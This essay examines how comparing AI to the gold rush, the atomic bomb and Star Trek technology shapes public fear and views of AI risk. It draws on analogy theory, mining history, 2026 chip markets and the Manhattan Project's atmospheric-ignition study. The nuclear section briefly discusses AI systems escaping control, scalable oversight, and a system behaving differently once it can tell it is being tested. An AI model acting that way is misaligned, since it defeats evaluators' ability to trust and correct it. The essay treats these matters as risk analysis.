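# Comparing AI to the gold rush, the atomic bomb and the holodeck: effects on public anxiety and views of AI risk

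## What a general-purpose technology is and why people explain AI by comparison

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that has usually required human intelligence, such as writing, programming, recognising faces or planning a journey. Most people have no training in how these systems work, and those who explain AI to them often compare it to something older. Investors speak of an AI gold rush, after the rush to California that began in 1848. Scientists and officials compare AI to the atomic bomb. Others compare it to the holodeck (a room that produces lifelike scenes people can walk about in) and the replicator (a machine that makes food and objects on request) in the American science fiction series *Star Trek*. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 comparisons. Someone who hears AI called a bomb is likely to picture different owners, dangers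 and laws from someone who hears it called a gold rush. Whether such pictures last, and whether they make people more afraid of AI or more willing to restrain it, has to be tested.

### A technology without a single use

Economists have a category for technologies as broad as AI. A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the criteria in 1995, and the economists Jovanovic and Rousseau restate them in plain terms. *Pervasiveness* means that the technology spreads to most sectors. *Improvement* means that it gets better over time and so keeps lowering its users' costs. *Innovation spawning* means that it makes other inventions easier, as electric current did for the refrigerator and the telephone exchange. (Economists shorten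 the term to GPT. The same letters in "ChatGPT" stand for something else, a generative pre-trained transformer, which is a type of AI model.)

*AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that AI meets all three criteria. Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), in the OECD paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, conclude more cautiously from early evidence that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, appears to have the defining characteristics. The size of its effect on productivity is less certain, and even economists who study the question explain it by comparison. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether generative AI is a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb made workers more productive as it spread, but once everybody had one, productivity growth fell back to its old rate. The dynamo, which generates electric current,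 stands for general-purpose technologies, whose effect on growth lasts longer. The microscope stands for inventions that improve the way people invent. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) still called the effect on productivity uncertain.

People explain AI by comparison because a comparison gives them a single image for a general-purpose technology, which has many uses. A vaccine has one use, so a reader can picture what it does when it works and when it goes wrong. But one AI model may draft a contract, look for faults in a bank's software and keep a lonely person company, and each of these uses has its own benefits and its own way of failing.

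Comparisons also leave things out. An essay published by the Rockefeller Foundation discusses two slogans from the debate on regulation, "an FDA for AI" and "an MPAA for AI." The first refers to the US Food and Drug Administration, a government agency that inspects a product before anyone may sell it. The second refers to the Motion Picture Association of America, through which the film studios rate their own films. One slogan implies state approval and the other self-regulation, but both obscure the fact that AI is neither an industry nor a set of products, whereas drugs and films are products of particular industries.

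### How a comparison carries beliefs across

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, as in "the AI gold rush". An analogy is an explicit claim that two things share a structure, used to draw a conclusion about one of them. In both, the source is the familiar thing (the bomb) and the target is the thing being explained (AI). An implication of a comparison is a belief about the target that people carry over from the source without being told it.

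In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) explains how that happens, using the comparison of the atom to the solar system. According to her theory, also called structure-mapping, the listener first matches the nucleus to the sun and the electron to a planet. The listener then discards attributes, which describe one object alone, and tries to keep relations, which join two objects. The sun's yellow color is therefore not carried over to the nucleus, but the listener can infer from the planet revolving around the sun that the electron revolves around the nucleus.

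People carry over some relations more readily than others. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but people who compare the atom to the solar system carry over only the difference in mass. Gentner explains this by the systematicity principle: people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, especially a system of causes. Mass belongs to such a system because the gravitational force between sun and planet, *F* = *Gmm′*/*R²*, equals each body's mass times its acceleration, so a change in mass changes the motion. The atom obeys equations of the same form, with electric charge in place of mass in the formula for the force. Temperature isn't in these equations, so people leave it out of the comparison.

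The same process applies when someone compares AI to the atomic bomb. The listener matches the weapon with an advanced AI system, the physicists with AI researchers, and the country that built the bomb first with whichever country leads in AI. The listener ignores the heat of the explosion and the metal casing but keeps the chain of causes, in which a state that has the weapon can threaten states that lack it, which causes its rivals to build their own. The listener then concludes that states will race to build AI, and perhaps that governments should take charge of the laboratories, even though the speaker may have meant only that AI is powerful.

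Comparisons can transfer feelings in the same way. Gentner notes that when Romeo calls Juliet the sun, he means that she appears above him and brings him hope, not that she is hot or gaseous. Comparing AI to the atomic bomb could likewise make people dread AI without giving them any particular belief about it.

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, divides analogical reasoning into retrieving a source from memory, mapping it onto the target and evaluating the result. People more readily retrieve sources that resemble the target on the surface. In an experiment by Trench and Minervino (2015), participants who had seen popular films such as *Jurassic Park* had to find a persuasive analogy for a new situation with the same underlying structure as a scene in one of the films. When the new situation also resembled the scene on the surface, 70% used the film; when it did not, 30% did. Experts are less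 swayed by surface resemblance. A chatbot that answers spoken requests sounds much like the computer on a *Star Trek* ship, which may be why people think of that comparison so easily, whether or not the two share a deeper structure.

When evaluating a comparison, a listener should reject any inference that contradicts what they already know about the target. People who know little about AI are less able to spot false inferences, and they are also the people most often given comparisons.

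The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue in *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* (1980) that people understand most abstract things only through more concrete ones. English speakers, for example, treat time as money when they talk about spending, budgeting or wasting it. Because money is limited, they reason about time as a limited resource too, without ever having decided that time is a kind of property. In Lakoff and Johnson's judgement, "each metaphor hides more than it highlights". People therefore need several metaphors for one abstract thing, and these often clash, as when people describe ideas both as plants and as cutting tools. A clash between the gold rush and the atomic bomb is thus no objection to comparing AI to either, but someone who knows only one of the comparisons may miss what it hides.

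### Three comparisons, four questions

Communication researchers call the same selectiveness framing. A frame is a selection of some aspects of an issue, and Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gives it four functions: to define a problem, name its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. His example is the cold war frame in American news, which presented a foreign civil war as a problem, communist rebels as its cause, their aggression as wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy.

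Danger and remedy are on Entman's list. For AI it helps to add access and power, because there the three comparisons lie furthest apart.

| | Gold rush | Atomic bomb | Holodeck and replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gets access?** | Anyone who hurries | A few states | Everybody |
| **Who holds power?** | Early claimants and toolsellers | Governments and their armed forces | The user giving the command |
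| **What is the danger?** | A bust | Mass death | Malfunction, or escape into fantasy |
| **What is the remedy?** | Clear property rules | Treaties and inspection | Better safety settings |

The answers come from the popular image of each source. Historians of California or of nuclear weapons would dispute some of them, but an implication can spread without being true of the source, as long as people believe it. A listener with a different image of the source will draw different implications. For example, a descendant of the Californians whom the miners drove off their land would hardly associate "gold rush" with opportunity.

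### Explaining, predicting and arguing

People use comparisons for different purposes, and a comparison that serves one purpose may be worthless for another. A teacher who compares electric current to water in a pipe has succeeded if the pupil understands current better afterwards, even though water spills from a cut pipe and current doesn't spill from a cut wire.

A comparison needs more support when it is used to predict AI's effects than when it is used to explain AI. Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, put AI in a line with the printing press, the steam engine, electricity, computing and the internet. The columnist Parmy Olson objects to the steam engine in particular, because it took well over a century to spread and chiefly changed physical work, its harm to workers has faded from memory, and nobody feared that an engine would go rogue and destroy civilisation. Olson prefers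 the internet, which spread fast and whose damage to privacy people can still feel. Each choice leads to a different forecast, so one favourite case is a poor basis for prediction. A forecaster should collect all the comparable cases, including those that don't fit the forecast, and see how often the predicted outcome followed.

The most demanding use of a comparison is in argument. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a guide to comparisons for people who write about the dangers of AI, gives a simple example: governments regulate cigarettes, which might do more harm than good, and AI might too, so governments should regulate AI. An opponent can deny that governments are right to regulate cigarettes or, more often, that AI is like cigarettes in the way that matters.

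Counting similarities doesn't show whether an analogy is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an absurd example. "Has the same colour as" among swans and "has the same length as" among line segments are both reflexive, symmetric and transitive relations, but the fact that swans of the same colour flock together is no reason to expect line segments of the same length to do so. The philosopher Paul Bartha, whose account the encyclopedia sets out, proposes two requirements instead. In the source, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the further feature that the argument attributes to the target. The target must also not be known to lack anything on which that connection depends.

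An argument by comparison works when its conclusion rests on a property that the two things share. Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and never took over the world, but that doesn't show that superhuman AI is no cause for worry. Calculators are harmless because they just do sums when somebody presses the keys, and AI systems that plan and act for hours on their own lack that property. Comparing AI chipmakers to the people who sold shovels in the California gold rush does support the claim that chipmakers will profit, for as long as their customers keep buying. Shovel sellers got paid whether or not miners found gold, and chipmakers get paid before their customers know whether AI will earn them anything.

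In the cigarette argument, suppose regulation is justified because a product exposes people to risks they cannot meaningfully consent to. If AI does that, then that is reason enough to regulate it, and the comparison with cigarettes is an illustration the argument doesn't need.

Many comparisons in the debate on AI risk never reach that point. The *Analogy Bank* refers readers to criticism by the researcher Matthew Barnett, who objects that people tend to choose comparisons to fit a conclusion they already hold. One of his examples likens training AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which is charming when small but may tear its keeper's face off when grown. He asks why the animal should be a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever, since people raise both and nothing in the comparison favours the chimpanzee except that it is frightening. Barnett accepts that the chimpanzee shows misbehaviour is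 *possible*, but denies that it shows misbehaviour is likely. He wants detailed claims about how AI systems work to replace such images.

Defenders of analogy reply that nobody has a tested model of AI systems that do not exist yet. Critics who extrapolate from present trends must also judge, informally, which trends will continue. Under that uncertainty, a comparison can raise questions that nobody had thought to ask, and a second comparison can raise others. The history of science offers some support for this reply. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, supposed that lightning would also be drawn to metal points, and concluded: "Let the experiment be made." The analogy gave a reason to test the idea, and the experiment then confirmed it.

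The reply does not answer most of Barnett's objection. A comparison can raise a question without being good enough to answer it, and in public debate speakers seldom go on to do the experiment. One modest safeguard is to present every comparison alongside one that suggests the opposite conclusion, and to say which features of AI are reasons to prefer one over the other.

### What a claim of influence needs

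Whether a comparison changes what people think about AI is a separate question from whether it is sound, because bad arguments can persuade people and good ones can fail to. For a comparison to change opinion and then policy, four things have to happen. First, it has to circulate in the press, in speeches or in films. Second, people have to use it in their own thinking. Third, it has to change their opinions. Fourth, either those opinions or the officials who share them have to change policy.

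Researchers can study each link, but evidence for one is not evidence for the next. Counting phrases in newspapers measures how widely a comparison circulates. But Entman warns that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience, because readers bring their own ideas. For example, a firm believer in civil liberties may reject compulsory AIDS testing even when a pollster presents it purely as a public health measure. Interviews and open survey questions can show which comparisons people use themselves.

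The best way to study changes of opinion is a randomised experiment, which measures a framing effect, a difference in opinion caused by how someone presents an issue. In the best-known example, which Entman uses, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the researchers said that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When they said that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22% chose it. Wording can therefore affect choices, but choosing between two descriptions of the same numbers is quite different from holding a settled view of AI.

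A survey finding that most people worry about AI does not by itself show that comparisons to the atomic bomb caused the worry. People who are already frightened may choose the comparison because it fits their fear. Comparisons can also affect policy without first changing public opinion. The Rockefeller Foundation's essay recalls that in 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers argued over whether Vietnam was more like Munich, where appeasement had failed, or Korea, where American troops had got stuck. Any influence these comparisons had was inside the government. Even there, it is hard to tell whether the Munich comparison persuaded an adviser to support escalation or whether the adviser already wanted escalation and found the comparison useful.

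## Economic history: what the gold rush comparison gets right and wrong

In the popular picture of a gold rush, anybody who hurries may get rich. This describes California fairly well in 1848 but badly in later decades. Companies with capital took over from individual miners, many merchants did well, and farmers who had never looked for gold lost land to mining waste. The comparison's implications for AI therefore depend on which years of the rush a person has in mind.

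### From the tin pan to the water cannon

James Marshall found flakes of gold in January 1848 at a new mill on the American River. Colonel Richard Mason, the military governor of California, visited the goldfields that July and described them in his *Official Report on the Gold Mines*. "No capital is required to obtain this gold," he wrote (reprinted in the Smithsonian's *Artifact and Analysis*). A labourer needed only a pick, a shovel and a tin pan, and some men were prising gold out of the rock with butcher's knives. According to American Heritage, 90,000 people set out for California in 1849 and another 90,000 in 1850. *A Golden State* (Rawls and Orsi, 1999) puts California's population at 10,000 in early 1848 and nearly a million by 1880.

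The figure of 10,000 leaves out Native Californians. The rush sped up the decline in their population, which New World Encyclopedia's *California Gold Rush* attributes to disease, starvation and genocide. American Heritage still describes California before the rush as a nearly uninhabited wilderness apart from a few small coastal towns. People who picture a gold rush as open access to unowned wealth also leave out Native Californians.

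Open access did not make most miners rich either. Using the censuses of 1850 and 1852, Clay and Jones (2008) found in *Migrating to Riches* that miners who migrated generally gained little or nothing. One reason is that miners with pans could reach only the gold that rivers had washed out, and most deposits had no river running over them. Digging for the rest paid much better, but it took years and required money, hired teams and people who knew how to find a seam.

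Instead of digging, some companies used hydraulic mining. They piped water down from a height and fired it through a nozzle at a hillside, then ran the loosened earth through sluices to separate the gold. The rest flowed into the nearest stream. In 1855 the nozzles were at most an inch across. By the 1880s they measured four to nine inches, and one eight-inch nozzle at the North Bloomfield mine discharged 185,000 cubic feet of water an hour.

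### The farmers downstream

Those figures come from a lawsuit that Edward Woodruff, a wheat farmer, brought against the North Bloomfield company in 1882 on behalf of local farmers, according to the National Archives' *North Bloomfield Hydraulic Mining Environmental Case*. By then the mines had washed more than 100 million cubic yards of gravel and earth into the Yuba River and its tributaries, and another 700 million remained. The debris had raised the bed of the Yuba above the surrounding country and destroyed the farms along it over an area two miles wide and twelve miles long. Woodruff had lost 125 acres. The city of Marysville survived behind levees, which its inhabitants paid for through a special tax and had to enlarge every year.

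The federal circuit court ruled for Woodruff on 7 January 1884, in *Woodruff v. North Bloomfield Gravel Mining Co*. The companies had argued that Congress and the state had tacitly authorised the dumping, and that they had acquired a right to it after so many years. The judges replied that nobody can acquire a right to a public nuisance by long use, and that a farmer who tolerates ten feet of gravel in the river has not agreed to more. The companies also asked to keep mining while they tried to hold the gravel back with a dam. Judge Matthew Deady answered that "the experiment ought not to be tried at the expense of the plaintiff". The court banned the dumping permanently, but offered to reconsider if the companies first installed a safe and effective remedy.

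Legal Planet's *The First Federal Environmental Law Decision* (2011) gives the case that title because the ruling in effect shut down a hugely lucrative industry. However, the ban covered the discharge of debris, not the water cannons themselves, according to Malakoff Diggins State Park. It also did not affect the Klamath-Trinity Mountains, where hydraulic mining continued until the 1950s. In May 1886 the same court held, in *In re North Bloomfield Gravel Min. Co*, that the company had violated the injunction by continuing to wash debris into a tributary of the Yuba, and fined it $1,500.

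This episode may be the most useful part of the gold rush comparison, though people who speak of an AI gold rush seldom have it in mind. The harm fell on outsiders and built up slowly, and the court stopped it about thirty years after miners began using the method. The farmers could follow the gravel upstream to the mines, an advantage that people harmed by AI may lack.

### Do the sellers of shovels win?

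The best-known lesson of the gold rush is that the merchants who supplied the miners did better than most of the miners. In *The AI Gold Rush*, an essay on the blog Digitopoly, the economist Shane Greenstein (2023) sets out when this holds. A rush needs a surprise, news that spreads fast and people too impatient to wait. For AI, the surprise was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The mobile network standard 5G, by contrast, surprised nobody because it had been years in the making. Few of the first people to rush in make money, but if the rush points to a large and lasting opportunity, Greenstein expects a supply chain of equipment and software to grow up around it.

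The slogan "the sellers of shovels win" leaves out the condition that their customers' business has to last. Greenstein's example of a successful supplier is Levi Strauss, whose customers were in a business that did last. He began in 1853 by selling tough canvas trousers to the men who dug mines, after most of the people panning rivers had given up. For AI, Greenstein thought the most likely counterparts were the chip designer Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the companies that rent out computing power.

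The prediction has been very accurate when measured by profits. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, more than half its revenue. Other suppliers grew too. Revenue at the chip company Marvell rose 52%, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026).

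Shareholders had a much worse autumn. The PHLX index of 30 chip companies fell more than 10% in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that it had lost that much two months in a row (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). By 4 December it was about 36% below its June record (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). Whether shareholders lost money depends on when they bought, since on 2 December the index was still 35.9% above its level at the end of 2025.

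The market fall on 4 December suggests how weak sales at AI companies, the miners in the gold rush comparison, affect chipmakers, who sell the shovels. Media reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its target. AI companies' sales pay for data centres, which need chips, so the chip index fell 6.4% that day. Nvidia fell 7.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

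Nvidia's shares are also a poor test of the slogan because the company had problems of its own. It missed the deadline for its quarterly filing after finding serious weaknesses in its financial controls. The US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining its accounting, which is not evidence of wrongdoing. *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) puts the loss in the company's market value at $2.6 trillion in seven weeks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in November (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia posts strong earnings amid Jensen Huang exit, reported SEC probe*). Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (2026) reports that chip shares jumped on the chief executive's reinstatement and lost most of the gain a day later.

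Investors did not treat shovel sellers as safer than miners when Nvidia's shares fell. That day, shares in Anthropic, which builds AI models and so counts as a miner, rose by more than 4% to a new high, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 in *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026). A supplier can also be more exposed than the image of a shopkeeper suggests. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), from secwatch.observer, notes that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, more than three times its revenue for the quarter. Nvidia is like a merchant who has ordered most of next year's shovels in advance, and who will do very well while the rush lasts but be left with unsold stock if the miners go home.

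### "Frontier" as permission

AI companies call their most capable models "frontier" models. In *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier draw on the same history to argue that this word, like talk of a gold rush, provides a "permission structure", a story that makes taking what belongs to others and breaking the rules look like progress. The essay first appeared in the magazine Jacobin, with a subtitle accusing AI's owners of using the label to place themselves above the law.

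Sanders and Schneier start from a dispute among historians. In 1893 Frederick Jackson Turner presented westward expansion as the source of American self-reliance and opportunity. From the 1980s Patricia Nelson Limerick and others answered that settlers had used the idea of the frontier to justify subjugating other people. Gold miners trespassed on public land, yet the authorities let them claim the minerals and exploit the water. Sanders and Schneier see the same pattern in companies that train models on copyrighted work without tested legal authority, hoping the law will not catch up. They also point to the Kenyan workers whom OpenAI paid little more than a dollar an hour to process data, some of it describing murder and child abuse. They warn that Americans who think of themselves as exempt from other countries' rules may slide into an AI arms race with China that one side must win.

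Sanders and Schneier give better evidence for the conduct than for their claim that the language caused it. A company that can train its models on other people's writing without paying has a motive to do so, whatever it calls the models. They give no example of an official who held back because of the word "frontier". The metaphor can also support their own position, since they use the gold rush to argue for *more* regulation, a public alternative to corporate AI and limits on corporate profits.

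Their comparison of training data to water in the American West is only partly sound. A farmer cannot irrigate a field with water that a miner has diverted, but an author still has the book after a company copies it, though the author may lose income. The gravel in the Yuba is a closer match, because there too one party profited while another bore the losses. The 1884 ruling is also relevant to their complaint that the public is accepting the private use of shared resources without protest, because the judges refused to treat years of toleration as consent to a harm that kept growing.

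### Where gold and AI differ

Once a miner took an ounce of gold, nobody else could find it, so latecomers to a goldfield had good reason to fear that nothing would be left. Many customers can use the same software. A business that waits a year before adopting AI can still buy it, and may well get a better model than one that hurried. The fear of missing out makes more sense for the companies that build the models, because they compete for scarce chips, electricity and skilled staff.

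Access to AI has also developed in a different order. Anyone with a pan could look for gold in California at first, and mining required capital only later. The builders of leading AI models needed capital from the beginning. Greenstein notes that OpenAI relied on several billion dollars' worth of equipment, which it got through its partnership with Microsoft. He described two possible futures. In one, an endless race for resources leaves only a few firms with leading models. In the other, which he thought more likely, costs fall and cheap applications spread fast. Both can happen at once. AI would then be open to users but closed to would-be builders, and the image of the lone prospector would not fit.

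Gold was already money, so a miner who found some did not have to persuade anyone to want it. An AI company has to persuade customers to want its product, and it can miss its revenue target even if its model works as designed. People who think an AI bust would mean there was no gold may therefore misread it. Share prices can collapse while the technology keeps improving, and a crash would be no evidence that AI is harmless.

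The rush also left behind something more like AI. Clay and Wright (2024), in *Gold Rush Legacy*, describe a "knowledge economy" in minerals that grew out of the rush, in which universities worked with mining companies, the federal government supported research, and useful knowledge spread in writing. Knowledge, like software, can be shared with many people without running out, and it leads to further discoveries, as a general-purpose technology does. But few people think of this legacy when they hear the words "gold rush".

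The comparison is weakest on danger. The miners' debris ruined strangers, but they lived along the same rivers as the miners and could go to the same court. One AI model may run in a hundred countries, so a fault or criminal misuse can harm people who share no court with its developer. The gold rush also has no counterpart to loss of control, in which AI systems pursue ends that people did not intend and people can no longer correct them. Gravel kept moving downstream after the miners dumped it, but it had no aims, and judges could stop the dumping just by giving orders to people.

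Someone who thinks of AI as a gold rush can easily imagine missing out, losing money in a bubble, or a few companies taking most of the wealth and ignoring the law. Evidence from California and from the markets of 2026 partly supports each of these fears, though it gives the least support to an ordinary user's fear of being too late. All of them concern what people do to one another for money. Clear property rules, competition law and compensation for damage are reasonable responses to them, but would do little about an AI system that its developer could not correct.

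## Nuclear history: what the atomic bomb comparison gets right and wrong

The atomic bomb comparison conveys a risk of mass death that the gold rush comparison leaves out. It also suggests that AI is a weapon that a government owns and decides whether to use. This suggestion is less reliable because companies own most AI, and because many researchers most fear a loss of control, in which no human makes the decision.

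### How the comparison spread

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence warning. Its signatories wanted the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among them. According to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers kept the sentence short to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to let experts see how many others took those risks seriously.

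The sentence ranks AI with nuclear war as a priority without claiming that the two work alike. It also mentions pandemics, which resemble runaway AI more closely than a bomb does because a virus spreads without anybody's orders. Critics nevertheless read the sentence as equating AI with nuclear weapons.

Two months later Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* gave the public images to go with the comparison, which people at AI companies were already using. The journalist Dylan Matthews recalled in an interview, *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (McCarty Carino, 2023), that he had seen Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* on a coffee table at Anthropic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said his company aspired to the level of ambition of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. By September 2026, Gibbons (2026) judged in *The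 Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear comparison had won out over at least fifty others.

People draw very different lessons from the comparison. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) uses Rhodes's book to examine why physicists kept working on a weapon they knew could destroy civilisation. Some thought the discovery was inevitable, some could not quite believe that the worst would happen, and others feared that the enemy would get there first. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned that a bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They added that Germany might be building one, and that the best reply would be a similar weapon. Tallarita finds the same arguments among AI developers and concludes that somebody will very probably build superintelligent AI if it is possible.

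That conclusion goes further than the history allows. A book about a weapon that scientists did build is bound to be full of reasons for building it. The fear of Germany also turned out to be largely mistaken, because Germany had mostly given up its own attempt by 1942, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The American project went on for three more years, which is a warning that an arms race can continue after one side has mostly stopped. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws almost the opposite conclusion from the Manhattan Project, that scientists have a good deal of influence over what they build and are responsible for how they use that influence.

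### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a few theoretical physicists at Berkeley to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski were among them, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Teller asked what the explosion would do to the air. An atomic bomb works by fission, which splits heavy nuclei, but its heat might also make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. This would release energy that heated more air and caused more fusion, perhaps until the whole atmosphere had burned.

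Oppenheimer took a train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the two men met at Compton's lakeside holiday home in Michigan and decided they needed more experiments to rule out the danger. Bethe meanwhile worked through the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

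Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report, LA-602, in 1946. A fire in the air can spread only if the burning air gains energy faster than it loses it. The gain comes from fusion. The loss comes mostly from electrons, which pick up energy from the hot nuclei and give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes. The three physicists called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

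*safety factor* = *rate of energy loss* / *rate of energy gain*

As long as this ratio stays above 1, the reaction dies out. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. In one version of the calculation they assumed that the chance of fusion depended only on the size of the nuclei, ignoring the electrical repulsion that keeps nuclei apart. The ratio fell as the temperature rose, but it never reached 1, and reaching the most worrying temperatures would have required far bigger bombs than anyone was then planning. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction and found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed.

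The 1946 report came a year after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. Bethe insisted that earlier calculations had already settled the question. Wiescher and Langanke are more cautious, because without measurements nobody could strictly call ignition impossible. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that even the 1946 report mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work.

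### Compton's number

The best-known part of the story is the least certain. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation in which Compton told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. He said it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis". According to Buck, the calculation gave a slightly lower figure, and the work continued.

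Other writers have since changed the number. Horgan gives it as one in three million, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper on AI risk, gives three in 100,000, which is 90 times as high. Kent found nothing in the 1946 report from which to derive any probability. When he asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier written that Buck misunderstood Compton. Kent doubts this, because Compton never corrected Buck's account, even though it made him look as if he had gambled with the planet.

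Whatever Compton said, three in a million is not obviously a cautious limit. The world had six billion people when Kent was writing, so a risk that size of killing everyone amounted to 18,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Kent estimates that to be consistent with the rules for radiation hazards, the risk of catastrophe could be no higher than about one in a million billion per year. He recommends that society agree on acceptable limits well before a risky experiment, and that the debate include experts with no stake in the experiment.

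### Can AI developers do the same sum?

In PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that companies building superintelligent AI should calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of it. He argues that saying "we feel good about it" is not enough. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* offers a possible method. It models how often weaker AI systems succeed in supervising stronger ones. If researchers tested this kind of supervision in realistic settings, they could use the failure rate as an estimate of the constant.

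One such number would not be enough, because developers keep releasing new systems. Suppose each new system has a 1% chance of escaping control, independently of the others. The chance that none of a hundred systems escapes is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The bomb makers faced a milder version of this problem. They had to reconsider ignition for hydrogen bombs and underwater tests, but nitrogen behaved the same way each time.

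Today's AI risk figures are researchers' personal judgements. Tegmark puts the threat from superintelligent AI at 90%. *The Perfect Apocalypse* (Bryant, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade was greater than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, says 50%, but only "because I haven't got a clue how to estimate the real number". Taken literally, even 10% is more than 30,000 times the risk at which Compton reportedly would have stopped. The comparison is rough because Compton's figure concerns a single explosion, while Hubinger's concerns a decade of work by a whole industry.

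No AI developer has an equivalent of LA-602. LA-602 compared two quantities that were known to settle the question, and the answer was reassuring even with pessimistic assumptions about each unknown. Nobody knows which quantities decide whether people keep control of a very capable AI system, so nobody can say what the most pessimistic assumption would be. Tests can show that a system behaves dangerously, but a system that passes them may still behave differently later, especially if it can tell that it is being tested.

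When physicists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, they took the idea seriously and found a way to check it. The story is better evidence of this than of scientists' willingness to risk destroying the world, which people often use it to prove.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and fear after 1945

Beginning in the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were and how much a person could control them. Two dimensions accounted for most of the differences. The first is dread, which is high when a hazard feels catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary. People fear dread risks more than their expected deaths would suggest. The second is unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new, invisible and poorly understood, or when its harm appears only after a long delay.

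Reactor accidents, radioactive waste and fallout score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Radiation is invisible, and the cancers it causes may take years to appear. One accident can contaminate a whole region, harming people who had no say in the matter. Nuclear war scores higher on dread than on unfamiliarity, because everybody has some idea of what an explosion does.

AI is plainly unfamiliar, since even its makers cannot fully explain how it arrives at an answer. Whether people dread it is less obvious, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has chosen to use it and can close the window. Comparing AI to the bomb could plausibly increase anxiety by making AI seem less like a tool people choose and control, and more like a danger imposed on them, such as fallout. Slovic and Lin (2026) describe a more direct connection between the two technologies in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence'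 or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. They warn that present AI systems could help to start a nuclear war by flooding leaders with information and speeding up escalation in a crisis.

The years after 1945 show that a terrible weapon does not necessarily produce steady fear. In August 1945 the polling company Gallup found that 85% of Americans approved of dropping the bomb on Japanese cities, though many of them were also frightened of it. The historian Paul Boyer describes in *By the Bomb's Early Light* a wave of fear and activism that had largely subsided by the end of the decade. Fear returned in the 1950s with news of fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. It faded again after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing above ground, though the weapons remained. Public attention followed tests, crises and treaties much more closely than the size of the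 arsenals.

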